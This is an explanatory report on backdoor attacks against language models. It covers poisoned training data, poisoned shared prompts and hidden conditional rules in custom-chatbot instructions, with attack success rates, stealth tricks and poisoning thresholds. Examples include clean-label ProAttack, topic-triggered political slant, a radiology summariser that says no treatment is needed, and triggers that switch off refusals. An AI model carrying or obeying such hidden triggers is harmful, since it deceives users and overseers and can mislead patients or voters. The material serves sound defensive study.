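# Attack success and stealth in prompt-based backdoors on language models

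## What a prompt-based backdoor is

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden rule that makes the model produce output chosen by an attacker when a trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a writing style, a topic or a prompt, which is the text that tells the model what task to do. In a prompt-based backdoor, the prompt either triggers the hidden rule or contains it.

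NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first backdoor attack by poisoning to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed their labels. The classifier learned to link the patch to the new label. Text was harder to attack because words can't be changed gradually the way pixels can, and the altered sentence should still make sense. Early attacks on text mostly used odd tokens that stood out. Researchers have since built triggers from long templates, themes and cross-language cues. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a trigger as a conditional pattern rather than a single string.

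### A worked example

Suppose a company uses 1,000 labelled reviews to train a model to sort film reviews into positive and negative. An attacker with access to the dataset picks 50 negative reviews, adds the same odd word to each, and changes their labels to positive. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples the attacker has altered, is 5%. Training on this data pushes the model towards answering "positive" whenever the odd word appears, whatever the rest of the review says.

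That is dirty-label poisoning, because a careful reader would reject the labels on those 50 reviews. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the word to 50 reviews that were already positive and leaves the labels alone, so every example passes a label check. The model learns a weaker link between the word and the positive label, since the praise in those reviews already accounts for the label. NIST notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples but are the more realistic threat. Many people can submit data to a training set without controlling how it is labeled.

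The company tests the finished model on 200 new reviews, 100 positive and 100 negative. The model classifies 184 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 92%. An unpoisoned model might have got 186, a difference too small to raise suspicion. The attacker then adds the trigger word to the 100 negative reviews, and the model calls 95 of them positive. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants, is therefore 95%. The ASR excludes the positive reviews because the model would mostly call them positive anyway.

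Even so, the 95% figure slightly overstates the attack's effect. If the model had already mistaken 8 of the 100 negative reviews for positive ones without the trigger, the trigger accounts for only about 87 of the 95. Published figures need the same correction, and on some tasks it is large. The two numbers also don't cover everything that can go wrong for an attacker. For example, a backdoor may fire on prompts that merely resemble the trigger, which the false trigger rate measures.

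Accuracy applies only when there is a correct label. For models that write free text, *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader metric called "clean performance", which can be any measure of how well the model does its ordinary job, such as translation quality.

### Tasks wrapped in prompts

The older way to adapt a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative was to fine-tune it, which means training all of its weights further on labelled reviews. Prompt-based learning turns the task into predicting missing or following words, which the model can already do. *PPT* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a favourable review followed by "It was" and a blank. The model fills the blank, and a small lookup table turns "great" into positive and "terrible" into negative.

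A hard prompt is ordinary, readable text added to the model's input. It can be written by a person or found by an automated search, which uses real words that may not form a sensible sentence. A soft prompt consists of learned vectors, which are lists of numbers that enter the model where the numerical representations of words would normally go. These vectors don't correspond to any words. Training adjusts them and leaves the model unchanged, so a firm can keep one copy of a large model and load a different small prompt for each task.

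A prompt that took skill or computing time to produce is valuable to other people. *POISONPROMPT* (Yao, Lou and Qin, 2023) describes marketplaces where prompt engineers sell prompts to users, and services that outsource prompts to specialists. Larger models that follow written instructions have made prompting even simpler, since a developer can now describe the task in plain language in a system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before every user's input.

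An attacker can poison the training examples, a tuned prompt that others will reuse, or the written instructions given to a deployed model.

### Poison in the training examples

Training examples for a prompted task contain the prompt, the input and the desired answer. To poison the training set, an attacker has to get altered examples into it but does not need to modify the model. NIST describes one way to do this with data gathered from the web. Some datasets are published as lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content. Attackers can also target instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good answers, because developers often collect those examples from many contributors. The trigger in a poisoned example can be an added word or, as in the attack called ProAttack, the ordinary task prompt itself.

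A defender can inspect different things depending on who trained the model. Fendley and colleagues found that researchers use "poisoning" for two different situations. In data poisoning, the attacker supplies data and the victim trains on it, so the victim can read every poisoned example if they know what to look for. In model poisoning, the attacker also controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model. The victim can then study the weights and the model's answers, but not the training set.

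An early attack of the second sort on prompt-based learning was BToP, introduced in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The paper assumed an attacker who releases a general-purpose model without knowing what anyone will use it for. Strictly speaking, BToP poisons plain text rather than prompt examples, using 30,000 sentences in a further round of pre-training. This training pushed the model's internal representation of the blank towards a fixed vector whenever one of six rare tokens appeared. The researchers then fine-tuned the model with prompts on six tasks, as an innocent user would, with 16 clean examples per class for four tasks and 64 for the other two. This small amount of training hardly disturbed the link between tokens and vectors, and each vector became attached to one of the task's labels.

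The average ASR was 99.5%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.5 percentage points, and on one task it rose. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any one of six triggers flipped a correct answer, which is a looser test than in the film-review example, where there was only one trigger. Still, the result shows why a clean fine-tuning set offers little reassurance. The users' data contained nothing suspicious because the model was already poisoned when they received it.

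### Poison in a shared prompt

Du and colleagues put the poison in a soft prompt instead of the model. The attacker trains the prompt on a mixture of clean and triggered examples while the model stays frozen, then uploads the prompt for others to download. A victim who loads it gets a prompt that is useful for, say, spam detection but also contains a backdoor. The attacker has to control the tuning of the prompt and needs some way to distribute it, but does not need access to the victim's copy of the model.

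The experiments covered eight datasets and three models (BERT, RoBERTa and T5), with 20 soft prompt tokens. The attack success rate (ASR) was above 99% in every case. Clean accuracy mostly held. But on a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question, T5's accuracy dropped from 92.5% with a clean prompt to 81.4% with the poisoned one, which a user with a clean prompt for comparison would have noticed.

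An attack's success rate needs to be corrected for errors the model would make without the backdoor. On the sentiment and spam tasks, models with clean prompts gave the target answer on at most about 10% of triggered inputs. On RTE, a small and difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa with a clean prompt gave it on 43.8%. The poisoned prompt raised this to 99.3%, a much smaller gain than the same rate would be on the spam task.

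Yao and colleagues extended the idea to hard prompts as well as soft ones, poisoning 5% of the training examples. ASR exceeded 90% throughout, and the loss of accuracy compared with clean prompts stayed under 10%. Soft prompts generally gave the attacker a higher ASR and a smaller loss of accuracy. The backdoor could work well even when the prompt performed poorly on its intended task. With LLaMA and a hard prompt, accuracy on a three-way inference task was only 46.5%, but the ASR was 93.2%. The link between trigger and output was evidently much easier to learn than the task.

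The backdoor is in the prompt, so that is the file a defender needs to examine. The base model is clean, and checking its weights finds nothing wrong. A hard prompt can be read, though tokens found by an automated search may mean little to a reader. A soft prompt consists of numbers rather than text, so the defender can study those numbers or load the prompt and watch how the model's behaviour changes.

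### Poison in the deployed instructions

The third place requires no training. In *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied services such as OpenAI's GPTs, which let anyone build a custom chatbot by describing in plain language what it should do. OpenAI had confirmed that people had created more than 3 million GPTs. The attacker builds one of these chatbots, writing sensible instructions for a task and adding one more that applies only when the trigger is present. They control only the instructions, since the underlying model belongs to a reputable vendor.

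Zhang and colleagues tried three increasingly subtle kinds of trigger: an inserted word, a type of sentence structure, and the topic of the input. With a topic trigger, the attacker does not alter the input, and any user who submits a news item on the chosen topic gets the attacker's answer. They tested six models, including LLaMA2, GPT-4 and Claude 3. With an inserted word, every model gave the attacker's answer on every triggered text message in a spam-detection test. Topic triggers reached an attack success rate (ASR) between 89% and 100% on an encyclopaedia dataset, but they failed where the model could not recognise the topic. When the trigger was any legitimate message, as opposed to spam, Mistral performed at about chance level.

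More capable models were generally easier to attack. In one test on product reviews, where guessing would give 17%, the attack success rate with an inserted word as the trigger was 56% for LLaMA2 and 97% for GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because better models follow instructions better, including malicious ones. The models in the study are now old, but this explanation gives no reason to expect newer ones to be safer.

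When the researchers also put wrongly labelled examples in the prompt to reinforce the instruction, the attack success rate (ASR) fell for four of the six models. Mistral's ASR fell from 97% with no such examples to 28% when two of the eight examples were wrongly labelled. This may be because a rule alone is clearer than a rule with a few examples that may not fit it, but the experiments do not settle this.

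The people at risk mostly cannot inspect these instructions. The platform can read them in full and screen them for conditional instructions. But a business that integrates the custom chatbot into its own product sees only answers, as do its customers, because the chatbot's builder keeps the instructions private to protect their work. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) similarly assumes that neither deployers nor users can access the poisoned system prompt. The rule is written in readable text, so it is hidden only from people who lack access to the instructions.

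### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Jailbreaking and prompt injection are also attacks that work through prompts, and people often confuse the two. Simon Willison (2024) complained of constantly seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's main user writes a prompt to get round restrictions on what the model may produce. A prompt injection exploits the way a language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text. In the direct form, the user adds instructions that override the developer's. In the indirect form, a third party puts instructions in a web page, document or email that the application will later read, and the user is often the victim.

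One way to distinguish a backdoor from a jailbreak is by who the victim is. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the system they are using, and *Beware EviLLM* (2026) points out that in many cases it is unclear who the victim is. That paper is about models that an outsider has manipulated to write insecure code, where the victims are clearly the user and anyone who runs the code.

A good test for a backdoor is whether the attacker planted a rule in advance that stays in force across inputs but has no effect until the trigger appears. All three kinds of prompt-based backdoor meet this test. An ordinary jailbreak does not, because the attacker types it and gets the result in the same conversation. Another common test is where the attack is stored. *Patcher* (2026), a paper on repairing backdoored models, distinguishes jailbreaks, which leave the model's parameters unchanged, from backdoors, which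 persist in them. This test works less well because, although it covers poisoned training data, it would exclude the shared soft prompt and the poisoned instructions, neither of which changes the model's weights.

The categories can still overlap, because "backdoor" refers to how a behaviour was introduced and "jailbreak" to the behaviour itself. For example, an attacker can plant a trigger that switches off a model's refusals. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) reports that a conventional backdoor of this type, planted by fine-tuning, reached an attack success rate of 95.2% on harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B.

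The hardest case to classify is a conditional instruction hidden in retrieved text. Many applications search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and place them in the model's context before it answers. Suppose an attacker adds a document to that collection with an instruction that applies only to questions about one company. This looks like a backdoor because the instruction is hidden and the system behaves normally on all other questions. But the attacker controls neither the model nor the developer's instructions, and the text reaches the model as data, as in an indirect prompt injection. The instruction also takes effect only when the search retrieves the document. This means the search itself can act as the condition, since a document retrieved only for certain questions affects only those questions, even if its instruction states no condition.

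Specialists disagree on how to classify PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants false documents so that a system gives a chosen answer to a chosen question. NIST's taxonomy puts it under indirect prompt injection. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) lists it with backdoors and data poisoning, among attacks on the training phase, although it involves no training. Li and colleagues leave out every attack that works only through prompts or retrieved text. For a defender, the label matters less than knowing where to look. If the poison is in a document collection, examining the model's weights or system prompt will miss it. The evidence is in the documents and in the record of which ones the search retrieved.

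## Ordinary task prompts as triggers

Some triggers are harder to spot than others because a reader would expect to find them where they are. The simplest example is the prompt that states the task. By contrast, a conditional rule in a system prompt is plain to anyone who can read it, and an odd word that recurs in a training set is easy to notice.

### What makes a trigger semantically consistent

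A semantically consistent trigger is fluent and fits the task. It is fluent if a competent reader would accept it, on its own, as normal language. Whether it fits depends on the surrounding text, so the same sentence can fit one dataset and look out of place in another.

A correct label is a property of the training example, not the trigger, though papers on these attacks often mention correct labels and natural prompts together. An attacker can put a wrong label on an example with a natural prompt, or leave the right label on one that contains a nonsense word. A backdoor in a system prompt involves no training labels.

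Each of these properties defeats a different check. Fluent text gets past a filter that looks for strange wording. A prompt that suits the task gives a human reader no reason to question it. Defences that look for a mismatch between a text and its label usually fail when the label is correct, according to *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023).

A rare nonsense word is neither fluent nor suited to its context, while an irrelevant but grammatical sentence is fluent but doesn't fit. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* gives the example of a question about databases followed by a remark about having watched a film. The same remark would fit in a collection of film reviews, so judging whether a trigger fits requires knowing the task. A normal task instruction, such as a request to judge whether a review is favourable, is fluent and fits as long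 as it accompanies reviews.

A prompt rewritten in a trigger style can keep its grammar and meaning and still look strange. An informal support ticket is unremarkable, but a database question in biblical English would make most readers wonder who wrote it. A style is semantically consistent only where people plausibly write that way. When the trigger is a topic, the prompt stays both grammatical and semantically consistent, because the attacker adds nothing to it.

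*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) uses "semantic" in another sense. It distinguishes syntactically triggered backdoors, which respond to specific tokens, from semantically triggered ones, which respond to what the input is about. A fixed task prompt is a syntactic trigger under this distinction, however well it fits the context. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes explicit triggers (characters or sentences) from implicit ones (style or sentence structure), and a task prompt would count as explicit. Neither classification shows whether a trigger would look out of place.

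### How ProAttack works

*Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProAttack, which uses the task prompt itself as the trigger. A longer journal version followed in 2025. The attack relies on a task having more than one reasonable wording. The attacker puts one prompt on some examples of the class they want the model to choose (the target class) and a different prompt on all the other examples.

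Suppose half of the 1,000 film reviews from the earlier example are positive. The attacker has two prompts, one worded as a question and the other as a statement with a blank. They attach the question to 50 positive reviews and the statement to the remaining 950. The reviews are unchanged and every label is correct. The question now always appears with a positive label, while the statement appears with one 47% of the time (450 of 950).

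During training, the model minimises ordinary prediction error on both groups of examples, and recognising the question is an easy way to reduce the error on one of them. *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes this learned link as a shortcut. Models tend to pick up simple features first, and a fixed question is simpler than the many ways a reviewer can express approval. When the attacker later attaches the question to a negative review, the model answers "positive" despite the text if the shortcut is strong enough.

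The shortcut may not form. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* notes that when poisoned examples are easy to classify, the model never learns to use the trigger. Besides the success rates, Zhao and colleagues offer some evidence that the shortcut did form in their experiments. When they plotted the poisoned model's internal representations of the inputs, they found an extra group that did not correspond to any of the real classes.

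Each row of the poisoned dataset has a sensible prompt, an untouched text and a correct label, so the poison is visible only when rows are compared. Sorting the data by prompt would reveal that all examples with one wording share a label. That would not happen by chance with 50 examples from a balanced dataset, but it could with six. If someone assigned that prompt at random to six of 32 reviews split evenly between two labels, all six would share a label about 2% of the time. A person who checks dozens of small datasets should expect to find an innocent case eventually.

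The backdoor activates only when someone uses the trigger prompt. If an application wrapped every input in that prompt, nearly every input would get the same answer and the operator would soon notice. The attack therefore makes more sense where the prompt wording varies between requests. Zhao Shuai, the first author, told Help Net Security (*A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*) that users often adopt public or shared prompt templates, so an attacker could introduce the backdoor by altering prompts in open datasets. People may therefore use the trigger unknowingly, and Xie and colleagues found that similarly worded prompts also activated the backdoor.

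### How well ProAttack works with plenty of data

Zhao and colleagues first tested the attack on three large text-classification datasets. The results below are for the smaller of two versions of BERT, an early language model. The comparison model was trained on the same task with prompts but without poisoned data.

| Dataset and task | Poisoned examples | Clean accuracy without poison | Clean accuracy with poison | ASR |
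|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: positive or negative film reviews | 1,000 of 6,920 | 91.6% | 91.7% | 100% |
| OLID: offensive or inoffensive posts | 1,000 of 11,915 | 84.6% | 84.5% | 100% |
| AG's News: four news topics | 9,000 of 128,000 | 93.9% | 93.6% | 99.5% |

Results for the larger BERT were similar, with an ASR of at least 99% on each dataset. Clean accuracy barely changed, although the smaller model lost about one point on OLID, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs, according to an appendix to the paper.

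These success rates need little correction for errors the model would have made anyway. Xie and colleagues attached the trigger prompt to SST-2 reviews and gave them to a clean BERT model, which chose the target label for 11.2% of them. Their backdoored model chose it for 99.8%.

Keeping the correct labels on poisoned examples usually makes an attack less successful, but here it made almost no difference. With the smaller BERT, a conventional attack using rare words and changed labels also reached 100% on all three datasets. An earlier clean-label attack, which made its poisoned examples by translating text into another language and back, reached between 72% and 93%. The strongest competing clean-label attack reached 93% on the news dataset and 98% or more on the other two.

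However, the poisoning rates were high, at 14% for SST-2, 8% for OLID and 7% for AG's News. With four topics of equal size in AG's News, the 9,000 poisoned examples would be more than a quarter of the target class. An attacker who contributes a few rows to a large public collection could not poison this much of the data, but someone who publishes the collection or writes its templates could.

### Six poisoned examples

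Few-shot training uses a handful of labelled examples per class. Zhao and colleagues used 16 per class on four datasets and 24 on OLID, with larger versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, as well as the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. The ASR exceeded 90% in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-Neo on MR, another set of film reviews, where it was 83.5%. These are best-case results because the researchers reported the ASR at whichever number of poisoned examples worked best for each combination, which ranged from four to ten.

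The attack was less stealthy here than with plenty of data. In 14 of the 20 combinations, the attacked model had lower clean accuracy than a model trained with clean prompts. RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 87.9% to 74.3%. Zhao and colleagues emphasise a more favourable comparison, with models trained without prompts, over which accuracy often rose. On COLA, a test of grammatical acceptability, GPT-Neo gained 14 points over the model without prompts but only about two over the one with clean prompts. The comparison with clean prompts is fairer, because a user who had adopted prompting would already have its benefits.

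The claim that six poisoned examples are enough comes from these experiments. With six, GPT-Neo's ASR was above 95% on four of the five datasets and 63.8% on MR. The paper's text counts MR among the successes and leaves out COLA, but its results show the reverse. BERT's ASR ranged from 78% to 99% with the same number of examples. RoBERTa's was only 34% on OLID, but its clean accuracy there had also collapsed to 37%, so the training as a whole had gone wrong.

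On the film reviews, the six examples made up 19% of the 32 training examples and more than a third of the target class. The result matters for people who adapt a model with a few dozen examples copied from somewhere else. They could read all 32 in a couple of minutes, but each would look fine. The result does not show that six examples would have any effect in a dataset of 50,000.

### The radiology test

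The journal version extended the attack from choosing a label to writing a summary. NTU's *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* (2025), an account by the team's university in Singapore, describes a poisoned model that summarised radiology reports. The triggers were everyday phrases a person might use to ask for such a summary. In 78% to 81% of cases where a trigger appeared, the model wrongly answered that no treatment was needed.

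That is lower than most of the classification results, but the consequences are easier to see. A patient who needs treatment could go without it, which is worse than a wrong sentiment label. Help Net Security reports that summary quality scores stayed close to those of clean models, so a hospital that checked only average quality might have found nothing wrong.

Summaries are also harder to check than sentiment labels. A reader can tell in seconds whether a film review is positive, but to confirm that "no treatment needed" is right, they would have to compare the summary with the full report and know enough medicine to judge it. A request for a summary would look normal, and an error in the answer might be apparent only to a specialist.

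### When the input's meaning is the trigger

Unlike ProAttack, which is triggered by how someone words the task, virtual prompt injection is triggered by what they ask about. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) defines the attack by a trigger scenario and a virtual prompt. The trigger scenario is a set of requests that share some characteristic, such as discussing a particular politician. The virtual prompt is an instruction the attacker wants the model to obey in that scenario, such as to describe the politician negatively. When a request falls within the scenario, the model answers as if the virtual prompt were appended to it. Otherwise it answers normally.

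The training set contains ordinary questions on the chosen topic, with answers that already follow the virtual prompt. The model learns to follow the prompt from these examples, and the prompt itself never appears in the training data or the user's input. Zhang and colleagues also tested topic triggers, in custom chatbots, but they wrote the rule out in the chatbots' instructions. Yan and colleagues concede that their attack is, strictly speaking, a "targeted poisoning attack" rather than a mainstream backdoor, because the trigger is the core meaning of the input, but it still meets this report's definition of a backdoor.

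They tested the attack on Alpaca 7B, a model trained on 52,000 instructions and answers. With 520 poisoned examples, or 1% of the data, the share of negative answers to questions about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 44.5%. For questions about OpenAI it rose from 6% to 72%, and for abortion from 10% to 32%. Just 52 poisoned examples raised the Biden figure to 40%. The quality of answers to general requests hardly changed.

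The 44.5% success rate is not comparable with ProAttack's 100%, because some of the test questions asked for plain facts, such as whom Biden had served under as vice president, and left little room for a slant. A better comparison is with a clean Alpaca that had the virtual prompt written openly into its input. Only 11% of its answers about Biden were negative, so the poisoned examples changed the model's behaviour more than the instruction itself did.

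Poisoning had a smaller effect when the goal was positive answers. Clean Alpaca already answered 82.5% of the Biden questions positively, and poisoning raised this to 93%. Das and colleagues ran more than 1,000 evaluations in which the model's own builder was the attacker, and they also found it hard to produce positive bias with either token or topic triggers. Topic triggers were generally more effective than token triggers at producing negative bias.

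A reader of this training data would find normal questions about a politician and fluent, relevant answers, with no odd phrase or special prompt linking them. The slant is in the answers, and Yan and colleagues found it hard to identify in the poisoned model's output without consulting other sources. A reader who collected all the answers on that topic would be more likely to notice it, since many would lean the same way. The answers also follow an instruction that has been removed, so they fit the questions slightly less well and are rated lower in quality. Sorting by prompt and label, which exposes ProAttack, would not expose this attack.

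### Style and emotion

A style trigger changes how a text is written but not what it is about. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* tested six styles: biblical, poetic, Shakespearean, informal, legal and step-by-step. When the backdoor was a rule in the system prompt, the Shakespearean style reached an average ASR of 99% on AG's News across seven models, and the biblical style reached 97%. Results varied more on customer-support tickets, where the Shakespearean style worked on 88.5% of tickets with GPT-4 but only 3% with GPT-3.5.

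Training a style trigger into a model was harder than training in a fixed sentence. With ordinary fine-tuning and a poisoning rate of 20%, a fixed sentence reached an ASR of 74.5% on LLaMA 3.1, while five of the six styles reached only 1.5% to 11%. When the researchers added a term to the training objective that directly rewarded the attacker's text, which only an attacker who controls the training could do, the ASR for the Shakespearean style rose by 83 points.

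The poisoned answers in these experiments were normal, helpful replies with the attacker's text added. A reader of the data would see that one request in five was in an unusual register, and that the answer to each contained the same sentence advertising a website. They would probably notice the advertisement before the style. But style triggers do not require altered answers. Zhao, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defense in Language Models*, planted one in text classifiers using correctly labelled examples, which a reader could identify as poisoned only from the writing itself.

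In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used emotional tone as the trigger. They rewrote neutral requests to sound hostile, cold, excited or humble while keeping the task the same, and paired them with the attacker's chosen response. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack success rate was at least 98.25% on each of their four main models, for both classification and instruction following. Unlike the style experiments, this attack needed no special training objective.

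To test whether the model was responding to emotion or only to surface features, Liu and colleagues took 200 requests in each of the four tones and rewrote them to remove the emotion. The ASR dropped from between 93% and 99% to zero. Adding capitals, repeated punctuation and emoji to neutral requests triggered the backdoor 45.3% of the time on average. When they normalised those features in emotional requests, the ASR was still 93.1%. Their conclusion that surface features alone cannot trigger the backdoor is too strong given the 45.3% rate, but the evidence supports their broader point that the model had learned to respond to more than a list of symbols.

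Liu and colleagues' comparison with virtual prompt injection also needs care because they implemented that attack by placing a fixed phrase naming the topic at the start of each instruction. The trigger is therefore that phrase, so the attack's ASR of more than 98% is weak evidence about backdoors that respond to the topic itself.

The instruction-following data contains 364 agitated, gushing or oddly meek requests, some of them abusive, among about 36,000. An angry message might be normal in a customer-service log but stand out in a collection of writing exercises. In either case, the replies would be a stronger clue, because they give the attacker's response regardless of the request.

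## What makes a backdoor stronger

Backdoor strength is how firmly a model has learned to link the trigger to the misbehaviour. The attack success rate (ASR) is the usual measure, but it cannot exceed 100%, so two backdoors with the same ASR may need different amounts of retraining to remove. Giving poisoned prompts more weight tends to make a backdoor stronger. This can mean raising the poisoning rate, the number of poisoned examples, the coefficient that multiplies their loss during training, or the training intensity, which combines the poisoning rate with the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

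### The weighted objective

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts the answers in the training data. If L_clean is the average loss on clean examples and L_poison the average loss on poisoned ones, the objective is

L = (1 − w) L_clean + w L_poison

where w is the weight of the poisoned examples. At w = 0 they have no influence, and at w = 1 the model learns from nothing else.

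In ordinary training every example counts equally, so w is the same as the poisoning rate, p. Suppose an attacker also multiplies the loss on each poisoned example by a coefficient, c. The clean examples then contribute (1 − p) L_clean and the poisoned ones cp L_poison. Dividing by the total, so that the two weights add up to 1, gives

w = cp / (1 − p + cp)

With a poisoning rate of 1% and a coefficient of 10, w is 0.1 / 1.09, so the poisoned examples have about 9.2% of the influence on training.

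Attacks with the same w can be very different in how easy they are to detect. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, an attacker could reach a w of 9.2% with 100 poisoned examples and a coefficient of 10, or with about 920 poisoned examples and no coefficient. A defender who read 200 examples at random would expect to find two poisoned ones in the first case and 18 in the second. The coefficient does not change the data, but only someone who controls the training code can set it. An attacker who can only contribute data could imitate it by submitting ten copies of each poisoned example, but a check for duplicates would find them.

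Published formulas do not always make clear the value of w, the share of weight that the training loss gives to poisoned examples. Zhao and colleagues write ProAttack's objective as the average clean loss plus the average poisoned loss. Taken literally, this would make w 50% at any poisoning rate. But they also describe training on the combined dataset, which would make w equal to the poisoning rate, so the formula is probably shorthand.

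### An early test of the loss coefficient

In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) varied the coefficient directly. They added a backdoor to an already trained classifier by making small changes to its weights. Their training set had one triggered copy of every clean example, so the poisoning rate was 50%. They put the coefficient, λ, on the clean loss, so w = 1 / (1 + λ). Raising λ from 0.001 to 1,000 lowered w from 99.9% to 0.1%.

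In a small network that classified film reviews, the backdoor worked less often as λ increased, while ordinary accuracy rose towards the original model's. At λ = 1, the network gave the attacker's answer on 92.5% of triggered reviews, and its ordinary accuracy was 75.8%, down from 80.0% before the attack. The 92.5% includes reviews whose correct answer was already the attacker's, so a backdoor with no effect would have scored about 50%.

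This trade-off depended on how far the researchers let each weight move. With λ still at 1 and a limit ten times looser, the backdoor worked every time and ordinary accuracy recovered to 78.9%. With a limit ten times tighter than the original, the backdoor scored 52%, which is close to no effect. A likely explanation is that clean and triggered inputs differ, so a model whose weights can move far enough can learn the right answer to one and the attacker's answer to the other. In that case, w mainly affects how quickly the model learns the backdoor. When the weights can move only a little, the two goals compete and w matters more.

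### How success rises with the number of poisoned examples

As an attacker adds poisoned examples, the ASR often stays low at first, then climbs steeply and levels off near 100%. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) measured the steep part in unusual detail, using a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 trained to recognise prompt injections. Lelle added a trigger to some of the injections, labelled them harmless and mixed them with 546 clean examples.

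| Poisoned examples added | ASR |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 15 | 31% |
| 17 | 39% |
| 19 | 56% |
| 21 | 79% |
| 23 | 92% |
| 25 | 100% |

The figures for 15 to 23 examples are averages of three training runs, and the others are from single runs. Clean accuracy stayed at about 95% throughout. Someone who tested only 10 and 25 examples would see the attack go from almost no success to complete success.

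ProAttack's results with a few dozen training examples follow a similar curve. On the SST-2 film reviews, the ASR for the larger BERT rose from 13% with two poisoned examples to 41% with four, 84% with six and 96% with eight. But the ASR does not always rise steadily. GPT-Neo's ASR on the MR reviews went from 63% with two examples to 48% with four, 64% with six, 58% with eight and 83% with ten. Lelle's average also fell, from 79% with 21 examples to 69% with 22, and the three runs with 22 examples had a standard deviation of 22 points. A single run in the steep part of the curve is therefore weak evidence of an attack's strength.

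Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) found a similar levelling-off in *MetaBackdoor* with a very different trigger, the length of the input. Their attack adds no words, and any text of the right length activates the backdoor. With 90 poisoned examples, the average ASR was 91.4% (± 8.5 points), and it approached 100% at a poisoning rate of about 5%. On their news-topic test, a clean model already gave the target answer on 25% of triggered inputs, so the backdoor accounts for only part of the ASR.

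The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends heavily on whether the attack changes their labels. According to *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023), an attack that changed labels reached an ASR of 100% with fewer than 300 poisoned examples, while a simple clean-label attack needed close to 3,000. A correct label that the model can already predict from the text adds little to the loss, even when w is high.

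Attack success also depends on the model and the trigger. With five of Lelle's poisoned examples, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen reached an ASR of 58%, while the smaller version was still at zero. With 25 examples, changing the trigger to a longer phrase of common words lowered the smaller model's ASR from 100% to an average of 79%. A threshold measured with one model and trigger therefore does not reliably predict the threshold for another.

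### The 250-document study

Larger language models usually train on more text. If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of that text, attacks would become harder as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need to poison a fixed share in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size they used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount. For the two smallest sizes they also tried half and double that. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

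The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text, and the successful attacks produced increases of more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The poison's weight, w, was less than a twentieth as large for the largest model as for the smallest, yet the backdoor was about as effective.

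The same pattern appeared when the researchers continued training Pythia 6.9B to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the ASR followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The pattern also appeared in fine-tuning, where GPT-3.5 Turbo passed an ASR of 80% on the language-switching task with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

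Souly and colleagues fitted a curve to the GPT-3.5 results. It implies that increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for an ASR of 80% by only about a sixth. They warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact figure means little, but the number needed clearly depends only weakly on dataset size over this range.

Souly and colleagues did not show that backdoors planted with 250 documents survive the further training that developers give a chatbot before releasing it. To simulate this training, they taught poisoned models to answer German questions in English. Training on at least 100 such examples brought GPT-3.5's ASR below 30%, and Pythia's fell almost to zero. They also leave open whether behaviours more complicated than producing gibberish, such as malicious actions by an AI agent, need more poisoned data.

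### When the share of poisoned examples matters

The results show that unrelated clean data barely weakens a backdoor. The extra clean data in these experiments had little to do with the backdoor because the triggers were artificial strings that ordinary text would almost never contain. In the fine-tuning tests on harmful requests, the researchers also added one refusal of a harmful request for every poisoned example, so only the number of harmless instructions grew independently of the number of poisoned examples.

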